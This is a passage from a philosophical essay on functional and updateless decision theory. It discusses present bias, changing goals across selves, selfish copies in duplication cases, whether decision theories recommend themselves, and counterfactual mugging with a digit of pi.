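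Yudkowsky doesn't accept this division either. He says an FDT agent takes her algorithm as fixed, rather than comparing it with others, and asks what its output should be, which is also a question about what to do now. Wei Dai objected that Schmied's reframing gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a simpler account in which people should do what is rational at all times. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. He doesn't think his framing is the final answer, though. In the series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full theory makes sense only with certain metaphysical commitments, which he believes are true.

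In *Coherent Care*, Demski gives a reason for refusing to split the question. He describes an agent as a collection of parts and decisions with a shared purpose, like a heart that pumps blood for the rest of the body. Good advice to such an agent shouldn't set her decisions against each other. Under one test he considers, it is a sign of conflict if some other way of deciding would be better by the standards of every decision-point in the problem. This test doesn't seem to rule out taking Right in Bomb, because an agent who is certain that she is real and that the bomb is in front of her would be worse off, by her own standards, if she switched to Left. Calling her choice incoherent requires giving some weight to the standards she had before she saw the bomb.

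The theories also still disagree about people who never made any commitment. Someone who has never heard of FDT and faces the bomb has no promise or loyalty to betray. On Schmied's proposal, nothing stops her from paying the $100, and it is too late for her to gain anything by committing herself. Under FDT, she should still take Left. In the 2019 discussion of Bomb, Dai imagined an agent who defends herself by saying that she never bound herself and cares only about what happens to her. He wrote that he wasn't sure how to answer her, unless someone could show something wrong with that kind of selfishness.

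## When discounting or new goals change what the agent wants

The agent who takes Left, knowing that it holds a bomb, still wants what she wanted before she looked. FDT's equation assumes this, because the agent judges every output by the same utilities. But people's utility functions change over their lives. People give extra weight to the present, so their preferences shift as time passes, or they come to care about different things as they get older. The equation doesn't specify which utility function the agent should use in these cases.

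### One choice or many

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to this question with their example of an agent who hates the gym but would get fit by going a few dozen times. Suppose she needs 40 sessions. Attending them all makes her fit, which is worth $1,000,000 to her, while skipping them all is worth $40,000, or $1,000 per session. A CDT agent stays at home, but an FDT agent notices that she will face a similar choice next week. If there are no relevant differences between the two occasions, her decision function gives the same output on both, so she can only go every time or never, and she chooses to go.

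CDT agents aren't quite as helpless as this suggests. Suppose the agent needs 40 sessions and has exactly 40 days left. After 39 sessions she would attend the last one, since it would then be worth $1,000,000. If she can foresee this, she will attend the 39th too, and by the same reasoning all the earlier ones. She stays at home only when no single session seems to matter, for instance because there is no deadline. FDT helps her coordinate with herself, but her preferences never change, so the example doesn't show what an FDT agent would do if she wanted something different each day.

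Present bias is a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting and produces the same kind of reversal. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to today and treats all later days alike. The following figures are an illustration, not a published result. A gym session costs the agent 6 in effort on the day and brings her 10 in better health in old age. Everything after today counts half. Today's session is then worth

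−6 + ½ × 10 = −1,

and each later session is worth

½ × (−6 + 10) = 2.

Every morning she thinks that she should go to the gym, but not today. Now suppose that she has *N* sessions ahead of her, including today's, and regards all *N* choices as one computation with one output. Going every time is worth

−1 + 2 × (*N* − 1) = 2*N* − 3,

and never going is worth 0. If *N* is 1 she stays at home, but if *N* is 2 or more she goes. With ten sessions ahead of her, going is worth 17. She has kept her present bias and hasn't bound herself to anything, and she still goes to the gym.

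By her own estimate, skipping today and starting tomorrow is even better. It is worth 2*N* − 2, or 18 with ten sessions. She can't follow this plan if her function has to give the same output every day. But the function takes her observations as an input, and if there is a calendar on the wall, Monday's observations differ from Tuesday's, so it can output "skip" on Monday and "go" from Tuesday on. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent compares whole policies, so she will choose this one. On Tuesday, however, "today" means Tuesday, and the best policy is to skip that day and start on Wednesday. The same thing happens every day, so she never goes, and gets 0 instead of 17.

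Whether an agent with present bias goes to today's session depends on how she describes her choice to herself, and FDT has no rule for that. She could ignore the calendar and describe her situation every morning as "a session today and more to come", so that her function receives the same input each time. But if she counts the sessions she has left, her input changes daily even without a calendar. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have the first kind of description in mind when they require that there be no relevant differences. Even under that description, someone with present bias always sees a difference she cares about, because one of the sessions is today's.

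In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) finds a similar gap in David Gauthier's defence of resisting temptation. Her example is a person who plans to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break but then wants to watch another. Gauthier points out that a tempted person often still hopes to resist on future occasions, so by her present preferences a rule of always resisting is much better than a rule of always giving in. Thoma replies that a rule of resisting with "just this one exception" would suit her better still. Even if people who allow themselves exceptions do worse in life, she can make a single exception to a rule against exceptions. Thoma concludes that Gauthier's argument works only for people who also want to treat similar choices alike.

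FDT doesn't need that extra desire, provided that the agent's function can't distinguish today from tomorrow. She couldn't get around this by wanting an exception, because it would be a fact about how she works. It might be true of a very simple program, but it is much less likely to be true of a person, who usually knows what day it is and can think of a reason why today is special.

### Personal rules and teams of selves

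The psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of willpower resembles the FDT agent's reasoning about the gym. In his view, people overcome their impatience by grouping similar choices under a personal rule, such as "I go to the gym on weekdays". A lapse then sacrifices more than one session, because it sets a precedent. Someone who skips today has less reason to expect that she will go tomorrow, and tomorrow she will have less to lose by skipping again.

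Suppose that skipping today lowers her chance of attending each later session by *r*. Going today costs her 1 overall, and it protects 2*r* for each of the other *N* − 1 sessions, so she should go if

2*r* × (*N* − 1) > 1.

With ten sessions ahead of her, *r* only has to be slightly more than one in eighteen. A CDT agent can reason this way because her lapse would cause the later ones by weakening her confidence. An FDT agent can use the same calculation, but her *r* also includes later choices that today's choice doesn't cause but that depend on the same function.

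Bundling helps only people whose preferences would otherwise reverse. If someone discounts at a constant rate, and each session pays off after the same delay, then a session that isn't worth the effort today won't look worth it next month either, and bundling ten of them only adds up ten losses. Bundling can also fail when there is a good excuse. If she skips because it is her birthday, she may still expect to attend on ordinary days. Then *r* is close to zero and she has no reason to go, which is the problem of the single exception again.

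Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (2013) describes self-control as a prisoner's dilemma among a person's successive selves. Each day's self wants the person to be a non-smoker, but if she quits today, she gives up her cigarette while later selves get most of the benefit. She therefore most prefers to smoke today and quit tomorrow. Tomorrow's self will have the same preference, so no self ever quits. Gold compares this to pollution, where everyone wants clean air but would most like everyone else to provide it.

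Gold's solution comes from a theory of teamwork developed by Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks which combination of everyone's actions would best serve the team's goal, and then does her own part. Gold suggests that someone can treat her successive selves as a team. She then asks what she should do as a person who exists over time, rather than what she should do now, and the answer is clearly not to smoke every day.

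Team reasoning recommends going to the gym for a different reason than FDT does. An FDT agent goes because her later choices depend on the same function as today's, and she judges the result by her own utilities. A team member goes because the best plan for the team assigns her that action. The team member doesn't need to think that tomorrow's self runs the same function, though Gold allows that a cautious one would consider whether the others will do their part. Gold also notes that the best plan for a team might include an occasional lapse, whereas Ainslie's account seems to require the same action every time. For example, someone with a fever should stay at home, and a team can plan for that without giving up its goal.

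However, a team needs a goal of its own. Gold says the team should obviously prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting, because each member does. She thinks it is less obvious that a person should treat her selves symmetrically, and she doesn't give a general rule for deriving the team's ranking from the selves' rankings. If today's self chose the ranking, it could put "smoke today, quit from tomorrow" at the top.

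A person also has to see the choice as one for her whole self, and Gold thinks that temptation makes this harder by drawing attention to what she wants now. Gold cites experiments by Daniel Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their later selves were more patient about rewards, and making people feel more connected increased their patience. She accepts that these people may have cared more about their later selves, which is not the same as reasoning in a team with them. She also mentions borderline personality disorder, in which impulsiveness often accompanies an unstable sense of self. This is weak evidence, since clinicians use both traits to diagnose the disorder.

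### Finding out what one likes

Ainslie's and Gold's proposals suit selves who want similar things and disagree mainly about which of them should make an effort. Real changes of goals are harder to handle, but sometimes an agent who seems to have changed goals has only learned what she prefers. In MacAskill's sandwich example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent expected to prefer avocado but found out that she likes hummus better.

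Demski replied that her prior already favours taking whichever sandwich she turns out to like better. Suppose she is at first 70% sure that she likes avocado better, and that eating the one she likes better is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. By her prior, always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while tasting both and then taking the better one has an expected value of 1. If she ends up choosing hummus, she is still pursuing her original goal of enjoying her lunch.

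The same answer covers many real changes of taste. If she stops liking hummus next year, eating whatever she enjoys at the time will still be the best policy. Another reader in that discussion suggested that, because people tend to come to like what they eat often, she might do best to eat the sandwich she likes less until she enjoys both, if she faces this choice often enough. Her choice would then change her tastes, but she could still judge the result by one standard, how much she enjoys her food over the years.

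A vegetarian who expects to stop caring about animals wants nobody to kill animals for her meals, whatever she may want in ten years. By her present utilities, a policy of eating whatever she wants at the time is a bad one. Demski's reply therefore works only where the earlier self is content to let the later preference decide, as the sandwich eater is. An agent who judges policies by a fixed prior needs to know which self's utilities to combine with it.

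### Whose utilities go into the equation

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss changed goals, but their model of the smoking lesion may also apply to them. The lesion affects what the agent wants, so they give her two possible utility functions, one that values smoking at $1,000 and another that values it at −$1. They assign each to a separate decision function, which finds its best output using its own utilities and treats the other's output like any other uncertain fact. If the same holds for one person at different times, then she should make each choice using the utilities she has at the time.

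Two gym sessions are enough to compare this with the alternatives. Suppose that the agent with present bias has one session on Monday and one on Tuesday. By Tuesday, Monday's effort is over and no longer counts, but its health benefit is still to come and counts as 5. The four possible plans then have these values:

| Plan | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Go both days | 1 | 4 |
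| Skip Monday, go Tuesday | 2 | −1 |
| Go Monday, skip Tuesday | −1 | 5 |
| Skip both days | 0 | 0 |

If each self uses her current utilities and treats the other's choice as independent of her own, she skips, because skipping gains her 1 whatever the other does. The agent therefore stays home on both days, although both selves would prefer that she go both times.

But the two choices needn't be independent, even if the selves count as different functions. Suppose Monday's self goes only if she predicts that Tuesday's self will go in return. Tuesday's self is in the hitchhiker's position. She already has the benefit of Monday's session, and under CDT she would now stay at home. Under FDT she considers that if her output were "skip", Monday's self would probably have foreseen it and skipped too. If Monday's self predicts correctly with probability *q*, a policy of going in return is worth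 4*q* to Tuesday's self and skipping is worth 5 × (1 − *q*), so going is better if *q* is above 5/9. Most people can probably predict themselves at least that well a day ahead.

So an FDT agent can sometimes keep a plan she no longer likes without giving up her current utilities. But this works only if her earlier self could have withheld something and would have done so. That condition is crucial in a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, the source of the hitchhiker. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit a large estate, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later.

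Suppose he can't sign anything. When he inherits, he no longer cares about the peasants, and nothing his younger self did depended on what he would do now. If he uses his current utilities, he should keep the land under FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about commitment is then false when goals change. The young man would have committed himself to giving the land away if he could, but the older man doesn't act as though he had.

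An agent could avoid this by always using the utilities she started with, as in the original version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory. The nobleman then gives away the land, and the gym-goer skips Monday and goes on Tuesday, which is the best plan by Monday's utilities. Such an agent never abandons a plan just because her wants have changed. But the result depends heavily on when she started. If the gym-goer had fixed her utilities on Sunday, both sessions would have been in the future and worth 2 each, so she would have gone on Monday as well. The starting point matters even more over a whole life, since a woman whose greatest wish at six was to drive a fire engine would still have to act on that wish at forty.

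This reading is also harder to defend than the verdicts that critics of FDT usually attack. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging gives up $100 for the sake of a policy that was a good bet by her prior. She still wants the money the policy was meant to win, so she can regret her luck and still approve of the bet. The older nobleman can't approve of giving away his land in the same way, because that policy serves an aim he now thinks worthless. An argument for ignoring new information doesn't by itself justify ignoring a change in one's goals.

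### A bargain between selves

McClennen suggested that the selves could cooperate. In his later work, as Thoma explains it, an agent should stick to a resolution if, at every stage, she thinks the result is at least as good as what she would get by planning around her later choices. In the table, going on both days is the only plan that both selves prefer to skipping both. A bargain between the selves therefore seems to lead the gym-goer to the right plan without putting either self in charge.

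Adding a third session on Wednesday makes more than one deal possible. Going on all three days is worth 3 to Monday's self, 6 to Tuesday's and 9 to Wednesday's. Skipping Monday and going on the other two days is worth 4, 1 and 4. Every self prefers either plan to never going, but Monday's self prefers the second plan and the others prefer the first. McClennen recognised that his account would need a theory of how selves should fairly divide what they gain by cooperating. FDT doesn't supply one, because its equation defines the best output for a single agent, not how two agents with different aims should split a surplus.

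Thoma doubts that the selves can bargain. If they are separate agents, Tuesday's self wasn't there when Monday's self made the resolution and never agreed to it. Thoma compares Tuesday's self to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest without being asked. It might be kind of him to return the favour, but he has promised nothing. If the selves are one person who has changed her mind, the other party to the deal no longer exists. Keeping the resolution would then be as odd as the farmer insisting on helping a neighbour who now dislikes him and would rather work alone.

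An FDT agent can answer the complaint about consent, because the hitchhiker's reason to pay doesn't depend on having promised. The driver stopped because she predicted payment, and the neighbour may have helped because he predicted help in return. But this answer will persuade only people who already think the hitchhiker should pay. It also doesn't help when the present and later selves have nothing to trade. Thoma mentions a pastry she would now prefer not to eat but knows she will want at four o'clock. Her present self can't offer her later self anything for resisting it, and no plan is better for both.

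When the earlier and later selves can trade, the terms depend on what the earlier self could have done. Suppose the nobleman's estate is worth 100, and signing the document would use up 10 in legal fees and leave 90 for the peasants. The young man will sign only if he predicts that his older self would otherwise give away less than 95. If the older man follows FDT, he gives away 95 and keeps 5, which both selves prefer to the document. If the young man had no way to sign, he would have no bargaining power, and the peasants would get nothing. Their share therefore depends on whether Russian property law lets him sign such a document, not on whose ideals are worth more. Thoma makes a similar complaint about McClennen's account, under which it can be rational to resist a temptation only because some expensive way of binding oneself was available.

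In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to combine the selves' wishes that doesn't depend on bargaining power. He argues that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. If Monday's and Tuesday's selves have equal weight, going on both days has the highest average, 2.5. But Pettigrew lets a person give more weight to selves more closely connected to her present one, which can bring the reversal back. Once she has been to the gym on Monday, she will skip Tuesday if she gives her Tuesday self more than two-thirds of the weight. To keep her plan, she may have to use the same weights on both days, even though a different self is present on each.

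Averaging the utilities of different selves also requires a common scale. The gym example assumes one, but it is hard to say how many units of the young nobleman's concern for the peasants equal one unit of the older man's pleasure in his land. Thoma has a more basic objection to making people serve preferences they don't have now. Someone who loves her friends may expect that having a child would leave her with less time for them and that she would stop minding. Averaging would count her future indifference in favor of having the child. Thoma thinks this indifference may instead give someone who cares a lot about her friends now another reason not to have the child.

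## Copies with selfish preferences, and whether the theory would choose itself

The older nobleman abandons his plan because he no longer wants what he once wanted. Someone who steps into a copying machine can abandon her plan even though she still wants as much ice cream as possible for herself, because "herself" now refers to a different person. Followers of FDT are supposed to act as they would have committed themselves to act, and it is hard to see how they can if their preferences are indexical in this way. A related question is whether an agent who could choose her decision theory in advance would choose FDT.

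### One scoop or two

Suppose a machine will copy a woman tonight. One of the two resulting people will wake in the left bed and the other in the right bed. Tomorrow someone will offer the person on the left a choice between one scoop of ice cream for herself and two scoops for the person on the right. The woman knows all this and cares only about her own ice cream. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, gave the basic case in the discussion of his post *Where Do Selfish Values Come From?* (2011), and a reader of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* retold it with ice cream.

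Tonight she thinks she is equally likely to wake in either bed. If the person on the left will be generous, she expects

½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 scoop,

and if the person on the left will be selfish, she expects

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ a scoop.

So tonight she hopes the person on the left will be generous. Tomorrow that person compares one scoop with none and keeps the scoop. She likes ice cream as much as before, and she already knew who would get the choice. She has learned only which bed she is in. A CDT agent who foresaw this would commit herself tonight to being generous, if she could.

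FDT would solve the problem if both people chose. If each could take one scoop or give the other two, they would be like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. They would get two scoops each if their shared function output "give" and one each if it output "take", so each would give, even if she didn't care about the other. But when only the person on the left chooses, the other can't give anything back, so no output of the function gets the chooser more than one scoop.

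FDT's recommendation then depends on how she defines V, the utility of the outcome. She should keep the scoop if V counts only the chooser's scoops, and give two away if it counts both people's. The equation doesn't determine which definition to use, because even a complete description of who ate what leaves out which of them is "me".

Setting her observations aside doesn't obviously help either. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent reasons from a point when the coin could have landed either way, but this case has no coin. Under a prior over ways the world might be, it is already settled that the person on the left will choose, so ignoring what she has seen makes no difference unless the prior also covers who she is.

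### Selfish agents and updateless choice

In the 2011 post, Dai asked how to build a selfish agent, and found three designs. The first agent's utility depends on her own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning machine. The second has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the individual she is to favour. The third starts out caring about everyone, but whenever she observes something, she stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

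The agent who cares about her own perceptions keeps the scoop. So does the agent whose concern narrows, because she stops caring about the person on the right once she sees that she is in the left-hand bed. According to Dai, both also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and neither is reflectively consistent, because they would have wanted beforehand to become agents who pay. The agent with the built-in description is stable, because nothing she learns changes her utilities. If someone wrote the description before the copying, it presumably fits both people equally well, so she gives the two scoops away. But Dai pointed out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so this design can't explain where human selfishness came from.

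A reader replied that a brain doesn't need a description if it can point to itself. A number that gives a position in one computer's files will pick out different data on another computer. In the same way, "me" can pick out whoever is thinking. This is a plausible account of how people can be selfish, and it also explains why copying causes trouble. The machine copies the pointer along with everything else, and each copy's pointer then picks out that copy.

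An agent who notices that her values shift in this way could repair herself. Dai thought that an AI with narrowing concern would freeze its values as they stood. A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and restore her earlier ones. If she restores the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Dai also considered that people might keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value not being too alien. He didn't choose between these options.

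If the woman fixes her values tonight, when she cares about both people who will wake up, the person on the left will give the ice cream away. If she waits until she has seen which bed she is in, that person will keep it. The gym-goer had the same difficulty, because her plan depended on the day she fixed her utilities.

Twelve years later, Dai listed indexical values first among the unsolved problems in *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever* (2023). He wrote that UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values, since the agent's utility function applies to whole histories of the world. A UDT agent can still favour one copy over another, provided it keeps favouring the same one whatever it observes.

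Dai has also suggested that this assumption explains why many people find UDT's advice bizarre in Bomb and counterfactual mugging. In Bomb, taking Left means burning for the sake of versions of oneself who find no bomb, and someone who cares only about the person now looking at the bomb has no reason to do that. Dai isn't sure whether indexical values are justified.

Ordinary selfishness can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose Omega takes the $100 from a children's hospital and would pay any reward to it. The coin has landed tails, so paying takes $100 from real patients for the sake of patients who would have received $10,000 if it had landed heads. Many people would probably still refuse, even with nothing to gain for themselves, because they would favour what happens in *this* world over what happens in others. Dai's agent with narrowing concern does this too, because after seeing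 tails she stops caring about everyone in the world where the coin landed heads. His suggestion is therefore more convincing if "indexical" covers the actual world as well as "me" and "now".

One reply to Dai compares selfish copies with people who discount hyperbolically. In both cases, versions of the same agent disagree about what is valuable, and the reply says rational agents should settle such disagreements by negotiating among themselves. It also says that precommitting to care about one's copies always makes sense, so failing to do so is irrational. That is good advice for the woman tonight, but if nobody has precommitted, it gives the person on the left no reason to be generous tomorrow. Negotiation wouldn't help either, because she already has the ice cream and the other person has nothing to offer her.

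A defender of FDT in the discussion of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued instead that every decision rule becomes somewhat incoherent if its followers are indexically selfish, so the problem isn't specific to FDT. He added that he isn't selfish in this way, and that if he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside it to be happy. Someone with his values can follow FDT consistently, but Yudkowsky and Soares present the theory as advice for agents with any values.

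### A guard and an inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025), a post on LessWrong, describes a case in which FDT, as published, goes wrong even without indexical preferences. Someone clones a deterministic agent and makes the two play a prisoner's dilemma. A random draw makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, but they can't communicate. In the table of payoffs, the inmate's comes first:

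| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position, but this doesn't affect the incentives. In either role, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects.

In FDT's published equation, a player's role is part of her observation *x*. The guard therefore chooses her function's output for the observation "I am the guard", while the inmate's action depends on the output for "I am the inmate". These are separate variables, and neither depends on the other, since a function can give different outputs for the two roles. The guard therefore treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so the inmate gets −1 and the guard gets 0.

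Before the draw, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to get either role can compare whole policies. Cooperating in both roles is worth (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 to her, and defecting in both is worth −0.5. Cooperating in only one role is worth 0.5, whichever role it is. If she could choose how she and her clone would decide, she would choose the policy version of UDT, under which they both cooperate, rather than the published version of FDT.

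The guard doesn't change the inmate's output by setting her own, even if both outputs have a common source in the mind that produces them. The post grants that some further computation may lie upstream of both variables. But the "do" operator sets a variable by cutting every arrow that leads into it, so setting the guard's output leaves that computation unchanged.

A reader of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* shows how twins in different positions might still reason their way to cooperation. Suppose one is in a red room and the other in a blue room. The first twin assumes that her function outputs "cooperate" and considers the computation that led to it. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives her twin's computation, which is equally valid and also ends in "cooperate". The guard and the inmate could probably do something similar, because subtracting 1 from all the guard's payoffs makes the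 two positions identical. The argument wouldn't work if their incentives really differed. It also relies on drawing inferences from the supposed output, including about the computation that produced it, which the published equation doesn't allow.

A commenter, Menotim, replied more simply that the problem disappears in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a policy. The agent would then set a single variable that her outputs in both roles depend on, and would choose to cooperate in both. The post's author accepted this and added a note limiting the argument to the published equation, but was disappointed that the paper hadn't used the preferred version. Dai had already removed the same flaw from UDT 1.0.

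The reply works in the game as described. Suppose the guard cares only about what happens to her own body. Under the policy version, she ignores the result of the draw, so she still treats the two roles as equally likely, and cooperating in both is worth 3.5 to her. Her clone makes the same calculation for the clone's own body.

It is less successful if there is no draw. Suppose everyone knows that whoever wakes in the left-hand bed will be the guard. After the copying, the guard cares only about the person on the left, who was always going to be the guard. The best policy for her is that guards defect and inmates cooperate, which gives her 6. The best policy for the inmate is the reverse, which gives her 5. Each does her own part of the policy she prefers, so both defect. The night before, not knowing which bed she would wake in, the agent would have committed both of them to cooperating.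 So even with the preferred version, an FDT agent with indexical preferences doesn't always act as she would have committed herself to act.

### When a theory should recommend itself

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself* raises against FDT an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares had raised against CDT. They had written that a theory isn't a strong candidate for the correct one if, by its own standards, its followers should change how they decide as soon as possible. Philosophers had been discussing this kind of test for decades. As Meacham explains, Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply a theory to the question of whether to use it. A theory is self-recommending, relative to given beliefs and utilities, if the choices its followers would make are among those the theory ranks as best.

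Meacham doesn't expect a theory to pass the test from every standpoint. Suppose someone knows how a coin landed but will forget before she bets on it. She would do better by following a rule to always bet on that side than by maximizing expected utility with her later beliefs. Similarly, someone who cares about everyone's happiness now but will later care only about money would prefer a rule that keeps her promoting happiness. Neither case shows a fault in the theory, so Meacham limits the test to agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same utilities and follow the theory without lapses.

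EDT and CDT both fail this limited test. An EDT agent would rather follow a rule of taking one transparent box, and a CDT agent offered Satan's apple would rather follow a rule of stopping after a hundred pieces. Meacham thinks his cohesive theory passes, but he is cautious because he defined the test for rules that depend on an agent's current beliefs and utilities, while the main version of his theory uses her initial ones.

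The guard and inmate case is a fair test by Meacham's conditions when a draw assigns the roles, because the agent's utilities can stay attached to one body throughout and she updates normally on learning her role. FDT's failure there therefore counts against its published equation, though not against the policy version. The ice cream case is more like the case of the woman who comes to care only about money, because the agent tonight values scoops for both of the people who might turn out to be her, but tomorrow for only one of them. It wouldn't be fair to reject FDT for failing there, but the claim that its followers always act as they would have committed themselves to act must also be restricted to cases that meet Meacham's conditions.

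Pettigrew (2023), in *On Choosing How to Choose*, gives a direct argument that no theory can be correct if using it is irrational by its own standards. If such a theory were correct, using it would be irrational. But it can't be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right answer, at least for someone who has no trouble working out what the answer is. The argument concerns a single choice, which theory to use, so it doesn't assume that a person's choices at different times should fit together. Someone who accepts time-slice rationality therefore can't dismiss it as easily as the older arguments from plans that people later abandon.

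Pettigrew points out that passing the test proves little, because a theory that permits everything permits its own use. He shows that ordinary expected utility theory passes. The value of using a theory is the average expected utility of the options it selects, weighted by the probability of facing each problem. That average is highest when the theory selects the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, as expected utility theory does. Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, often fails. Pettigrew calculates that some cautious people who follow it should expect to do better with a less cautious version.

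But he uses a form of expected utility theory in which the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent chooses, and he leaves CDT and EDT for later work. His calculation also assumes that adopting a theory doesn't change which problems the agent will face. That assumption fails when there is a predictor, because whether an agent ever sees a full transparent box depends on what she would do if she saw one.

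The predictor also makes Pettigrew's direct argument easier to resist. Schwarz notes that decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational. For example, a blackmailer would leave a man alone if she knew that he would irrationally refuse to pay. If he could choose his decision theory beforehand, he might rationally choose a mistaken one because it would deter her. Adopting a theory has consequences of its own, so it can be a bad choice even if all the theory's answers are correct.

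So a causal decision theorist can accept that CDT sometimes recommends its own replacement and deny that this is a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares can't give the same defense in the case of the guard and the inmate, because they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory endorses. By that standard, their published equation isn't the theory they want.

### What a CDT agent would become

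A CDT agent who can rewrite herself becomes Yudkowsky's "Son-of-CDT", not an FDT agent, because the rewrite can't affect a prediction already made.

Suppose a predictor scans her brain on Monday, she rewrites herself on Tuesday, and another predictor scans her on Wednesday. Each then offers her the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. She takes one box from the Wednesday predictor, because her new way of deciding caused him to fill it. She takes both from the Monday predictor, even if he waited until Thursday to work out his prediction from Monday's scan, because the date matters less than whether the prediction causally depends on the rewriting. For the same reason, she cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of herself made on Wednesday but defects against one made on Monday.

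An FDT agent would treat the two predictors alike, and would treat both copies alike too if they still shared her decision function. Defenders of FDT see Son-of-CDT's behaviour as an arbitrary mixture of rules, but it makes sense by CDT's standards, because the CDT agent who rewrites herself changes exactly the choices where doing so has a good effect. Her rewriting shows that CDT does not recommend itself, but it doesn't support FDT.

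In some populations, she wouldn't rewrite herself. Dai imagines many UDT agents and a few CDT agents who meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once, without knowing which theory their opponent follows. Suppose everyone has the inmate's payoffs and one opponent in ten follows CDT. UDT agents cooperate, because if their shared reasoning led them to defect, they would all get −1. They average 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4, so a CDT agent who switched to UDT would halve her average payoff.

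Another of Dai's readers doesn't think this is a serious problem for UDT, arguing that you always benefit when other people believe your choice is tied to theirs and you know that it isn't, just as you benefit from cheating when nobody can catch you. Dai still asks why UDT should count as an advance if CDT agents can have good reason not to adopt it. A UDT agent wouldn't switch to CDT either, because the others who share her reasoning would also switch and they would all end up with −1. In this population, followers of each theory would choose to keep it, and CDT's followers earn twice as much.

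## How much knowledge the agent should set aside

Everyone in Dai's population starts out knowing how many CDT agents there are. In most decision problems, likewise, the description supplies the probabilities and the agent's prior matches them. Real agents have believed different things at different times, so Greene's question to Gauthier about which earlier time counts arises again for them.

Take counterfactual mugging, with its $100 payment after tails and $10,000 reward after heads. If the prior that the agent consults gives heads a probability of *h*, a policy of paying is worth

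*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100,

which is positive if *h* is above 1/101. Before the toss she thought *h* was ½, and by that prior she should pay. Once she has seen the coin, *h* is 0, and by that prior she should refuse, as a CDT agent would. A prior that is too recent therefore loses her the benefits of commitment.

A very early prior can do worse. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a Lizard World whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy everywhere else is to update on what she sees. If an agent's prior gives this world enough weight, she will refuse to pay Omega on Earth in order to earn the lizards' reward. If the lizards would pay $10 billion, even a one-in-a-million chance of ending up among them is worth $10,000, about twice the $4,950 she expects from a policy of paying Omega. She will still refuse after forty years on Earth without seeing a lizard.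 She can't easily avoid this by starting with a narrower prior, because she needs a broad one to learn what kind of world she is in.

Demski concludes that a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in her prior bears on the choice, and he thinks this is a large assumption. In *Coherent Care* he calls the need for a prior a real drawback of the theory. CDT and EDT agents need only their present beliefs, but one must also specify a UDT agent's prior, including which mathematical truths it already contains.

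### A coin made of arithmetic

Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd, it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been even. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 to her. Then she gets a faster computer and proves the digit is even, and Omega asks for the $100. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a post on LessWrong, points out that now that she has the proof, this is like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

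The post still gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face Omega on its behalf. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI's only decision is whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept. It seems that a reflectively stable agent must also pay after seeing the proof.

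That argument works only if there was a time when the AI didn't know the digit. Anyone who was around before an ordinary coin toss once didn't know the result, but the digit was always even. An agent who could compute it from the moment someone switched her on was never in doubt, so no earlier self of hers would have taken the bet. Textbook probability theory describes reasoners who are certain of every mathematical truth, and by the prior of such a reasoner, a policy of paying was always worth −$100.

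For everyone else, the answer depends on how far they have got with the calculation. Suppose the agent first tries a quick method that is right 90% of the time, and it comes out even. She now gives "odd" a probability of 0.1, and a policy of paying is worth

0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910.

If she then uses a method that is right 99.9% of the time and gets the same result, the policy is worth about −$90. The policy stops being worthwhile when she is roughly 99% sure, even though only her beliefs have changed.

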